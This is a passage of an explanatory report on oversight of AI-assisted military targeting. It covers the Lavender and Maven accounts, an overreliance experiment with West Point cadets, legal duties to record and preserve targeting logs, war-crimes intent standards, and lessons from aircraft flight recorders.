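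The 10% figure has two larger weaknesses. B. said that when targets ran short, officers lowered the rating at which a person became a target. A lower threshold lets in weaker cases, so the error rate on those days was probably higher than in the sample. The rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. Former White House official Brianna Rosen argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* that the margin of error could be much greater for this reason. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that there has been no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

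The Israeli military rejects the investigation's account. In a description of its methods that it updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) repeats that Lavender is only a database. It says that before a strike, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike. Under these procedures, a person's presence in the database is not sufficient grounds for an attack.

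Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' account, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect", citing later Washington Post reporting. However, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The two accounts also differ partly because the military describes its rules while the officers describe what they did, and people under pressure don't always follow the rules. The accounts conflict more directly over what Lavender is. +972's sources say that it rates nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, but in a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denies using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person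 is a terrorist".

Complete logs from those weeks would look quite different depending on who is right.

| Entry in the log | If the officers are right | If the military is right |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a junior target | Often about 20 seconds | Long enough to examine the evidence |
| Sources opened | Little beyond a check of the person's sex | The underlying intelligence |
| Rejections | Mostly women | Anyone with weak evidence |
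| Rating and threshold | A score from 1 to 100, with a threshold that moves | None, or none used to identify militants |

The military's description gives no figures for review times, rejections or errors. Publishing even totals for the first two months would help settle the argument, without naming a target or an intelligence source.

### How many wrong recommendations get through

Lavender's reported error rate makes it easy to see why the number of rejections matters. Suppose reviewers at a busy headquarters receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reject 20. Even if every rejection was justified, at least 80 wrong recommendations passed. In general:

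wrong recommendations approved ≥ wrong recommendations − rejections

The team can calculate the minimum number of wrong recommendations the reviewers approved without knowing which rejections were justified. The real number could be higher. If the reviewers had rejected 20 recommendations at random, they would have caught about two of the wrong ones and approved the other 98. The calculation also requires a sound estimate of the model's error rate. If the rate were somewhere between 7% and 14%, the minimum would be between 50 and 120.

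Exercises offer a more direct measure, because the organisers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. For targeting, the organisers could plant errors like the one in the harbour case, where only the date on the second tab revealed the mistake.

If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 20%, but because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 33%. If they caught 100 of 500, the interval would narrow to about 17% to 24%. These intervals are valid only if the tests are independent, so the team would learn much less about the whole headquarters by giving all 50 errors to one tired officer.

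The exercise also has to include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medical decisions, each participant saw 12 AI recommendations about blood transfusions and neurosurgery, three of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. Three errors per person are enough to study a group but not to grade an individual, since somebody who normally catches half of such errors has a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

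Armed forces might not run such tests unless someone requires them to. According to Just Security, few of the military AI bills introduced in the US Senate in 2026 specifically require monitoring or reporting of overreliance.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues provide some of the first experimental evidence on overreliance in a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did an online exercise. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

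Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

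The main results come from the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

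The last row is the most relevant to targeting because it leaves out trials in which the advice was correct. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, background in AI and performance in practice. The adjustment for practice matters because people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, and the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The cadets still did better after the adjustment, which is encouraging, but an 8% rate would be serious in a campaign with thousands of recommendations.

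The second row shows that both groups ignored a lot of good advice, a problem that would be missed if reviewers were judged only by the errors they catch. Some participants may have distrusted the AI and others may have felt sure of their first answer, but the experiment could not separate these causes. Kahn and colleagues see the same problem in the Vincennes case, where, by their account, the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's computer.

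The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). If working officers respond as the cadets did, showing them a model's error rate for the current version and terrain could improve their decisions.

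The results may not apply to a targeting cell. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box and label first, which probably makes overreliance worse in practice. The cadets also had not just worked a long shift, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment could not test whether people overlook things when the software gives no alert, which was one of the reported problems before the Minab strike.

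A more accurate model may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of Maven, an improved version would make fewer mistakes, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

### Reviewers who know they are timed

People reviewing targets may change their behavior once they know that software is timing them, making the logs look much better without reviewing any more carefully. If a commander demands at least 60 seconds per target, a reviewer can decide in 20 and wait. If the rule is to open every source, they can open each tab and close it without reading it.

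No published experiment seems to have studied target reviewers who know they are timed, so the size of this effect is unknown. The objection is persuasive for time and clicks, which reviewers can easily fake, but weaker for planted errors, because waiting 40 seconds doesn't help a reviewer notice that a database entry is eight years old.

A force could test whether timing reviewers makes them check more carefully or only teaches them to wait. It would measure review times and detection of planted errors before and after telling reviewers they are being timed. Suppose the typical review time rises from 20 seconds to 65, with most approvals coming just after the 60-second mark, but reviewers catch 12 of 50 planted errors, up from 10 of 50. The small rise in detection could easily be chance, and the reviewers have probably learned to wait. If they caught 30 of 50, the timing would have helped,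 even if they resented it.

Reviewers can also adapt to planted errors. They may learn what the organisers' fakes look like, though varying the errors would help. They may also reject anything doubtful during an exercise and go back to approving it in a war. Counting wrongly rejected targets would expose some of this. People who expect a test are probably also more alert than usual, so a detection rate of 20% in an exercise may well be higher than the rate on an ordinary night shift.

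Planting fake targets in live operations would give a more realistic figure, but a fault in the safeguards could lead to a strike on a real building. A safer check is to send a random sample of real recommendations to a second reviewer who can't see the first reviewer's decision. If they disagree, someone should investigate the target, preferably before the strike. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the target is valid, since both reviewers may trust the same outdated entry.

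## Does the law already require these records, and could they prove a war crime?

No treaty requires an armed force to record what its targeting software recommended or how a reviewer responded. But states have legal duties to check their targets and to investigate suspected war crimes, and some lawyers argue that states can't do either properly without such records. Prosecutors could use any records that exist, but the most relevant crimes depend on what a person knew, and the records are only moderately good evidence of that.

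### Duties to check, suppress and investigate

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. According to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, the United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. What is feasible depends on the time available, so planners who have had a site on their list for years can check far more than a crew chasing a missile launcher.

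The protocol also requires states to punish its most serious violations and suppress the rest, and requires commanders to report violations to the authorities. Under a customary rule identified by the ICRC, states must also investigate war crimes that their own forces allegedly committed. These rules give little detail. Slides presenting the Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019), written in partnership with the ICRC, list a lack of clear standards and "implicit obligations" among the problems the guidelines were meant to address. Some of the guidelines' content is advice, as their subtitle, *Law, Policy and Good Practice*, indicates.

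European human rights law is more specific. On 4 September 2009, a German colonel ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that insurgents had hijacked. The bombs killed insurgents and civilians, including Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged twelve and eight. German prosecutors closed their case against the colonel, and Hanan complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had not investigated properly. Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* calls the duty to investigate a "detachable obligation", which means Hanan could complain about the investigation without asking the court to rule on the bombing.

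In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had to investigate effectively and had done so. An effective investigation must be able to establish the facts and identify those responsible, and the authorities must take reasonable steps to secure the evidence. It may also have to cover how the operation was planned, which today could include the software that recommended the target.

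Three of the seventeen judges thought the court had no jurisdiction over the case. The majority relied partly on Germany's exclusive right to prosecute its own troops in Afghanistan, so the duty may not apply everywhere European soldiers operate. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021), ECCHR, a legal group whose founder represented Hanan, still considers the ruling significant for operations abroad. The ruling doesn't bind the United States or Israel, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

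### Does a duty to investigate imply a duty to record?

The argument for an implied duty is that an investigation must be able to establish the facts, and when software proposes a target, some of those facts exist only inside the software. A state that uses such a system without logs therefore makes part of any later investigation impossible. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, derives a similar duty from the rules on attack. He argues that weighing military advantage against civilian harm requires a record of the information the system used and the options considered, and that effective precautions require tamper-resistant records of every input and decision.

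Every Casualty's *Casualty Recording in Human Rights and Humanitarian Law* finds that states' duties under international law to account for the dead and missing are partly written down and partly implied by human rights.

The contrary view is based on the fact that treaty drafters have asked for records when they wanted them. The First Geneva Convention requires each side to record details that could help identify enemy wounded and dead. A 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war requires its parties, as far as practicable, to record and keep information about the explosive ordnance they use, so that others can clear what failed to explode. That may be the closest existing treaty duty to the one Khachatryan wants. A force that obeyed it would record where it dropped its bombs and what kind they were, but would not have to record its reasons for dropping them.

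The European court's language also supports the view that states have no duty to create these records. A state must take reasonable steps to "secure" evidence, which suggests that the evidence already exists, and the court accepts that fighting may force investigators to use less effective methods. There is also little state practice to support a customary rule. Every Casualty reports that states frequently neglect even their duties to account for the dead.

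The contrary view seems right as a description of current law. The main exception is logs that a state already holds. If the state learned of a suspicious death and then let those logs disappear, it would be hard to argue that it had taken reasonable steps to secure the evidence.

The duty to take precautions may be a better basis for recordkeeping than the duty to investigate. In the SiteRank example, one in five recommendations in coastal towns was wrong. A force that kept no record of outcomes would not know this, and could hardly claim to be doing everything feasible to verify the targets SiteRank gave it. This argument supports recording model versions, locations and results, but it gives much less support to recording the kind of detail a prosecutor would want, such as how long a colonel kept a window open.

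### Legal holds and Rule 37(e)

American civil courts have a detailed rule about lost electronic evidence. A party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be months before anyone files one. Its lawyers then normally issue a legal hold, which should include turning off automatic deletion.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept the files, lost them by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and can't restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge may impose severe sanctions only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. Before the current version took effect in 2015, some federal courts had allowed juries to assume that lost information was unfavorable to the party that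 lost it, even if the loss was merely negligent.

Suppose families of the clinic's patients sued the company that makes SiteRank, a court let the case go ahead, and the company could not produce its log.

| How the log disappeared | What the judge could do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| A fire destroyed the server and its backup, despite sensible precautions | Nothing |
| The company deleted its copy, but the military has an identical one | Nothing, because the families can get the other copy |
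| An automatic schedule deleted it after the families' lawyers had written, because nobody stopped the schedule | Repair the harm, for example by letting the jury hear how the log was lost |
| A manager deleted it to keep it from the families | Tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company |

Under the last two rows, a careless company would be in a much better position than a dishonest one, even though the families would be missing the same evidence in both cases. Intent is also hard to prove. A law that made targeting logs compulsory could reasonably be stricter and let a court presume that a missing log would have counted against whoever had to keep it, unless there was a good explanation for its absence.

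A more basic limitation of Rule 37(e) as a model for strikes is that it applies to civil lawsuits in federal courts, where foreign victims of American strikes can rarely bring a case. The statute that lets people sue the US government for wrongful acts excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from combat in wartime. An officer could truthfully say that nobody expected a lawsuit, and then the duty to preserve records would not arise.

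Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), anyone who intentionally destroys or tampers with evidence can face up to five years in prison. The offence does not cover careless loss.

### What should start a hold after a strike

A military therefore needs a trigger based on the strike, not on the prospect of litigation. Sensible ones would include:

- a report from anyone involved that civilians may have been hurt, such as the one analysts made within minutes in Kabul
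- an allegation from a family, a journalist, an aid group or another government
- later images that show a school, a clinic or another protected building at the site
- the discovery that the information behind the target was wrong, even if nobody has reported a casualty

A hold on a strike's records should start before the military decides whether an allegation of civilian harm is credible. US Africa Command denied for a year that its strike near El Burr had killed civilians, so a hold that waited for the command to accept the allegation would have started a year late. Holding the records of a strike that harmed nobody takes some storage and a little of an administrator's time.

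Even a prompt hold can come too late to save the records. Suppose the harbour headquarters keeps recordings of its screens for 72 hours. Colonel C-03 approved the strike at 07:41 on 12 May. If headquarters learned at noon on 15 May that the building was a clinic, the system would have deleted the recording of the colonel's screen about four hours earlier. It would have deleted the 11 May recording of T-31 changing the age limit on 14 May. The safer rule is to keep everything connected with a struck target until somebody has properly assessed the result.

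The order also has to cover all the relevant records and systems, which for the harbour strike would be the settings history, the model file, the contractor's servers and every database that fed the recommendation. A hold after Minab that covered only Maven would have missed the analyst's 2019 note.

The people under scrutiny shouldn't carry out the hold. The European Court of Human Rights found that Colonel K. should not have taken part in interviews and visits during the first two days of the inquiry into his own strike, but that his involvement had not compromised the result. In the harbour case, T-31 may well be the system's administrator, who would normally be the first to receive a hold order.

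### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Besides the existence of an armed conflict, the prosecutor has to prove that the accused directed the attack, that the target was a civilian object, and that the accused meant a civilian object to be the target. For the clinic, the strike log and the correction of 15 May would be strong evidence for the first two points, and nearly all the argument would be about the third.

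Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. A colonel who believes he is bombing a naval depot doesn't know that he is bombing a clinic, even if his belief is careless. The statute treats a mistake of fact as a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge.

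Carelessness in verifying targets is not a separate crime under the statute. Rona helped draft the document defining the elements of the court's crimes. In *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), he says the drafters deliberately left out failures to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague for criminal penalties. A log could therefore prove a plain violation of the law of war without proving a war crime.

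Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and it falls between carelessness and intent. Authorities disagree about whether it is enough for a war crime. Kumar cites support for the view that it is. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, and the ICRC takes the same view of war crimes generally in its study of customary law. The ICC has been stricter. In 2009, its pre-trial judges in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba read Article 30 as excluding recklessness. In 2014, its appeals judges in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga required virtual certainty that the consequence would follow.

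The American military also interprets "wilfully" strictly, generally taking it to mean deliberately. In 2015, US forces struck a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, also in Kunduz. The military found that some personnel had broken the rules, but said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. A defendant might therefore have been convicted at the Yugoslav tribunal but be acquitted at the International Criminal Court today on the basis of the same log.

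Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what somebody was thinking, so they infer it from conduct. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. That seems right. She adds that the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended such an attack nor consciously accepted the risk. The public evidence doesn't establish that. Staff who trusted an old database entry and never looked at the site may not have known they were taking a risk, which would point more to negligence than recklessness.

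Rona sees another route to prosecution in the US War Crimes Act, which covers violations of a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings as far as possible. He reads this as making it a crime to fail to take precautions. He has to stretch the list of buildings a little to include a school, but the clinic would fit more easily because the list includes hospitals and places where the sick are collected. Rona expects no prosecution under the present administration, but argues that a later administration could bring charges because no time limit applies to war crimes that result in death. If he is right, a prosecutor might need the logs decades from now.

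### A warning dismissed, and a warning never shown

Suppose T-31 had left the age limit at two years. Colonel C-03 opens the recommendation at 07:40:10, and a yellow box appears with the words "Database entry last checked March 2018". The colonel closes the box at 07:40:14 and approves the target at 07:41:00 without opening the details tab.

The log would prove that the box appeared and that somebody using the colonel's account closed it after four seconds. That is long enough to read six words, but it doesn't prove that the colonel read them. If he did, he learned that the entry was old, not that the building was a clinic. The prosecution would probably fail under Article 30 as the ICC has interpreted it.

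The warning's wording matters a great deal. If the box had read "Health ministry register lists a clinic at this address", closing it without checking would be much more serious. If the colonel had then typed "strike anyway" as his reason, the prosecutor would have strong evidence of knowledge. The exact text is worth keeping because a log that recorded only "warning dismissed" could not distinguish these cases.

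To decide whether the colonel was reckless, the court would ask how large a risk he knew he was taking. Kumar quotes the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who gave the example of someone shelling a town and taking a "high and unjustifiable risk" of killing civilians. Older logs could help measure the risk. Suppose C-03 had dismissed 40 such warnings before, and analysts later found that 2 of the 40 sites were civilian. The risk would be around 5%. If they had found 14, it would be around 35%, and much harder to justify for a building that nobody urgently needed to destroy. The prosecutor would also have to show that the colonel knew these results, perhaps because he had opened a report containing them.

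The defence could use the same logs. If the yellow box had appeared on 190 of that day's 212 recommendations, the colonel could say that it didn't help him tell a doubtful target from an ordinary one. This wouldn't excuse him entirely, but it would move some of the blame to whoever designed the warning.

In the original harbour case, T-31 has raised the limit to ten years, so no warning box appears. The log therefore shows that the colonel did not ignore a warning. It also shows that he never opened the second tab, which is evidence of carelessness but only very weak evidence of intent.

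Attention would turn to T-31, who might have written "too many alerts, approvals too slow" when changing the setting. That would show poor judgement, not a wish to hit a clinic. The ICC would be unlikely to prosecute T-31, who launched no attack. A person who assists a crime is liable there only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and if the colonel committed no crime, there was nothing to assist.

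The state could still have broken the law. Bo argues that feeding a targeting platform outdated data and failing to set its checks on data age correctly would itself violate planners' duty to take precautions. An early American account of Minab blamed human error, not technology, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* doubts that the two can be separated neatly. T-31's change illustrates the difficulty because it was a human choice that took effect only through the software.

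For individuals, a charge of neglecting a duty may fit better than a war crime. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) points to Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor would have to show only that a legal duty existed and that the accused culpably neglected it. If a written order had required a senior officer to approve any change to the age limit, that order and the settings log might provide most of the evidence against T-31.

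This gives reviewers an incentive to look at less, because a prosecutor can then prove less about what they knew. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance on AI could turn a person into a passive approver of its recommendations. Such a person is hard to convict under Article 30. A prosecutor might argue that the reviewer suspected the truth and avoided confirming it, and the logs could support that argument. They would be stronger evidence if a colonel had opened the second tab for every other target that morning and skipped it for this one than if the colonel had never opened it.

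### What a commander knew

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The prosecutor must show that the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The prosecutor must also show that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes, or to refer the matter to the authorities.

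Logs could be very good evidence on both points. Suppose a general receives a weekly report listing dismissed warnings and the civilian sites her forces have struck. The log shows that she opened the report on 8 May, and that over the next two weeks nobody changed a setting, issued an order or contacted the military police. She would struggle to claim she had not known. If the log showed she had never opened it, the prosecutor could still argue that she should have known.

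But Article 28 requires an underlying crime. If the general's reviewers made honest mistakes, they committed no war crime, and the "should have known" standard doesn't turn their mistakes into one. Rona writes more broadly that a commander who should have known that a policy would lead to deadly violations of the law of war could certainly face prosecution. That may be possible in some national courts, but at the ICC the violations would themselves have to be crimes. Article 28 would matter most if some reviewers were approving sites they knew to be civilian and the reports showed it.

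The record of what a commander did next can also help the defence. The ICC convicted Bemba as a commander in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because they thought the trial judges had misjudged what measures he could have taken from another country. A log showing that a general suspended SiteRank in coastal towns on the day she read the report could support her defence.

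### Getting a log admitted

ICC judges have no fixed test for electronic records. They weigh a record's relevance and reliability against any unfairness to the accused, and can admit it and decide later how much to rely on it. American federal courts require enough evidence to support a finding that a record is what the party offering it says it is. Since 2017, a qualified person has usually been able to provide that evidence in a written certificate, including for copies verified by a hash.

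Chain of custody is the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did with it. If an officer exported the harbour log on 16 May, the file should record the officer's name, the time, the method, the hash of the copy and every later transfer. If the drive then spent a weekend in T-31's desk, the defence would suggest that T-31 had altered the log, and the custody record would show that T-31 had the opportunity. A matching hash that an outside custodian had received at 08:00 on 12 May would rebut that suggestion, at least for the entries made before then.

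The court would probably still want an engineer to explain what the software counted as "opened", whether the clock was right, and whether the box could have been hidden behind another window.

The *Berkeley Protocol*, from the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for collecting public digital material such as videos, satellite images and web pages. Investigators should record where and when they found each item and who collected it, and keep an unaltered copy with its hash. It wasn't written for classified military logs, but a log is often most useful alongside the material it covers. Kumar cites a Reuters finding that the Minab school had years of easily found activity online. Archived pages could prove that this information was public before the strike, and a log could show whether anyone had searched for it. Together they would help a court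 decide whether a better check had been feasible.

### When a state refuses to hand it over

The state that holds the log may refuse to produce it. Article 72 of the Rome Statute lets a state object if it believes disclosure would harm its national security. Before refusing, the state must try to find a solution with the court, such as a summary, a redacted copy or a closed hearing. A hash tree built from the fields of each record would let the court check that the unredacted parts of a copy were genuine.

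If the state still refuses, the court's options are limited. When it has asked a member state for cooperation, it can draw its own inference about whether a fact existed. If the state has broken its obligations, the court can also report it to the other members or, in some cases, to the UN Security Council. The Yugoslav tribunal had claimed more power when its appeals judges ruled in 1997 that states could not withhold evidence from it simply by invoking national security. Governments negotiated the weaker Article 72 the following year.

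Inferring what a withheld log contained is also awkward in a criminal trial, because the defendant is a person and not the state. It would be unfair to presume that a colonel saw a warning because his government hid the log. A court could more easily draw an inference in his favour. In 2008, ICC judges halted Thomas Lubanga's trial for several months because prosecutors could not give the defence potentially helpful documents, most of which the UN had supplied in confidence. A government that withheld a targeting log could cause the same problem, and the accused might go free.

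Coalitions add a further obstacle, because a member state of the court has to ask for another government's consent before handing over material that government gave it in confidence. The Netherlands relied heavily on American intelligence for the Hawija strike, so it might need US consent to give the court a log of a similar strike today.

States outside the ICC generally have no duty to cooperate with it. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, and Rona concludes that the court has no jurisdiction over Minab. In 2021 the court ruled that its jurisdiction extended to Gaza, a ruling Israel disputes. Even if the court could try an Israeli officer over a target that Lavender had rated, it would have no practical way to make the Israeli military produce the logs.

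### The recordings that helped Colonel K.

The investigation of Colonel K. shows how records can protect an officer. His criminal liability depended mainly on whether he had believed that only insurgents were near the tankers. He said he had, and so did the others in the command post. His colleagues' testimony alone would not have been very convincing, but prosecutors also had recordings of the radio traffic with the American pilots and infrared video from the jets. They found nothing in the radio traffic suggesting that he expected civilian casualties, and the video matched what an informant had reported.

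The European Court of Human Rights gave these recordings a lot of weight, describing them as evidence that "could not be tampered with" and noting that investigators had secured them immediately. This was an important reason why the colonel's involvement in the early inquiry did not ruin it. Ordinary recordings can be altered, so the court's confidence probably makes more sense as a judgement about these particular ones, since they came from another country's aircraft and the colonel had little opportunity to change them.

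The full record reflects worse on the colonel than the outcome suggests. To get the jets, he declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy when they were not. He also rejected the pilots' suggestion to fly low over the tankers to scatter the people around them. But he chose smaller bombs than the pilots recommended. The prosecutor considered any breach of the mission's internal rules irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful.

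Most of this evidence was of limited use to Hanan. His lawyer saw only the unclassified parts of the file, six months after prosecutors had closed the case. A German appeals court then rejected his request to have charges brought, partly because he had not discussed the radio transcript and the video thoroughly enough. The court was unsure which evidence he had been able to see.

The recordings also left out the most important conversation. Colonel K. had at least seven calls put through to the informant to confirm that no civilians were present. The prosecutor's published list of evidence mentions no recording of those calls, and only one member of the command post, a captain, was there when the information came in, so prosecutors had to rely on his account of what the informant had said.

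## What do flight recorders and other compulsory recorders teach?

The investigators of Colonel K.'s strike had to work with whatever the jets and the radio network happened to have recorded. Airline investigators are in a better position, because the law specifies in advance what an airliner must record.

### Flight data and cockpit sound

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, heading and the positions of the controls. American rules require at least 88 measurements on newer airliners, so investigators know in advance what data to expect. The cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation and radio calls, along with engine noise, warnings and clicks. Investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed or when the landing gear came down, according to the American aviation regulator's rule *25-Hour Cockpit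 Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (FAA, 2026). Both recorders keep their memory in an armoured case that must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C.

After a serious accident in the United States, the flight recorders usually go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The recorders are much more useful because the board is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the FAA, and publishes its findings. An airline in another country can then fix a fault that killed another airline's passengers.

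The international rules on aircraft accident investigation come from Annex 13 to the 1944 convention on civil aviation. Desjardin (2020), in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*, sets out the main ones on behalf of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate.

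Annex 13 also limits what a state may disclose for other purposes. The protected records include cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details and the investigators' own analysis. The raw measurements from the flight data recorder are not on that list, so they have less protection than records of what people said. An authority that the state designates, which may be a court, can still release a voice recording if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

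Many states fall short of these rules. According to ICAO's figures from October 2020, effective implementation worldwide was about 49% for laws protecting cockpit recordings and about 42% for arrangements that let safety and judicial investigators cooperate while staying separate. The annex also never defines "cockpit voice recordings". The pilots' federation, IFALPA, complains in *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023) that states therefore disagree about which devices the protection covers. A rule on targeting logs could easily lead to similar disagreement about whether it covers headset audio or a recording of a reviewer's screen.

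### The door plug and the lost audio

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet as the aircraft climbed out of Portland, Oregon. It landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the plug separated at 17:12, but the audio investigators recovered began at 18:31, more than an hour after landing.

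The voice recorder had worked as designed. It kept the most recent two hours and recorded over anything older, so someone had to cut its power by about 19:12 to save the recording of the plug coming off. The airline's manual told crews to pull the circuit breaker as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure. The crew didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late to save the recording.

The flight data survived because that recorder held about 68 hours. A third device, which airlines use for routine monitoring, held data from the accident flight and the eight before it. Engineers used its data to study how a plug without its bolts could have stayed on during earlier flights. But investigators could not establish whether anything besides the noise stopped the captain and a flight attendant from reaching each other over the interphone. If the equipment or the training was at fault, other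 crews may have the same problem.

A cockpit voice recorder with a two-hour memory works best for crashes, because a crash cuts the power and stops the recording. If the aircraft lands safely after an incident, the recorder keeps running and erases the evidence. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway where it shouldn't be. Targeting software poses the same problem, because nothing switches it off when a bomb hits the wrong building, and it goes on producing recommendations and deleting old files.

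Reminders have not stopped crews from recording over audio that investigators need. The NTSB asked in 2002 for procedures to switch the recorder off after a serious event, and the FAA advised airlines to adopt them in 2003. Twenty years later, two airliners nearly collided in Austin, Texas, and both kept flying until their recorders had overwritten the audio. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as the crew, responsible for saving a recording. That should help, but a recorder that holds more hours of audio is safer because it can keep the recording even when everyone forgets to save it. Similarly, keeping records longer by default is probably safer than relying on someone to issue a legal hold after a strike.

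### The 25-hour rule

With a 25-hour recorder, Alaska Airlines would have had until about 18:12 the next day to save the recording. ICAO and the European Union already require 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built since January 2021. The NTSB asked the FAA for the same requirement in October 2018, after an Air Canada jet lined up with an occupied taxiway in San Francisco and descended to 100 feet before climbing away. The FAA issued its rule on 2 February 2026, more than seven years later.

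An August 2026 FAA notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives the dates now in force. Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 must have a 25-hour recorder. For most other new aircraft that need a voice recorder, the requirement starts with those built from February 2027 or February 2029, depending mainly on weight. Existing airliners have until 16 May 2030 to comply, under a law Congress passed four months after the accident, so an older airliner can still legally fly with a two-hour recorder.

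Cost explains some of the delay for existing aircraft. The FAA estimates the extra cost of a 25-hour recorder in a new aircraft at $5,209 at most. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000, or some $582 million across a fleet of 23,273. Armed forces would probably also find it cheaper to require logging in the contract for targeting software than to add it later, though updating software is easier than rewiring an aircraft.

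### The record Boeing's workers never made

The most important missing record in the case was from the factory, not the cockpit. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts and opened the plug there so that a team could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedures required a "removal record" for such work, but nobody made one. Somebody then closed the plug without the bolts, and nobody inspected it. None of the staff the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened it. The investigators had to infer from physical evidence that the bolts were missing. For example, the bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused.

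The nearest equivalent in the harbour case is T-31's change to the age limit for warnings, a small job that removed a safeguard a day before it was needed. At Boeing, a removal record would have documented the work and specified the inspection needed afterwards, but the company relied on workers to start the record themselves, under instructions that had caused compliance problems for at least ten years. Targeting software could require a similar check when a warning is weakened, by logging the change automatically and holding it until a second person approves it.

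### Cars and robots

Road vehicles and robots offer three more models, which differ mainly in how much they keep.

| Recorder | What it keeps | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder in a car | Speed, braking, seat-belt use and similar data for a few seconds around a crash | Did the driver brake? |
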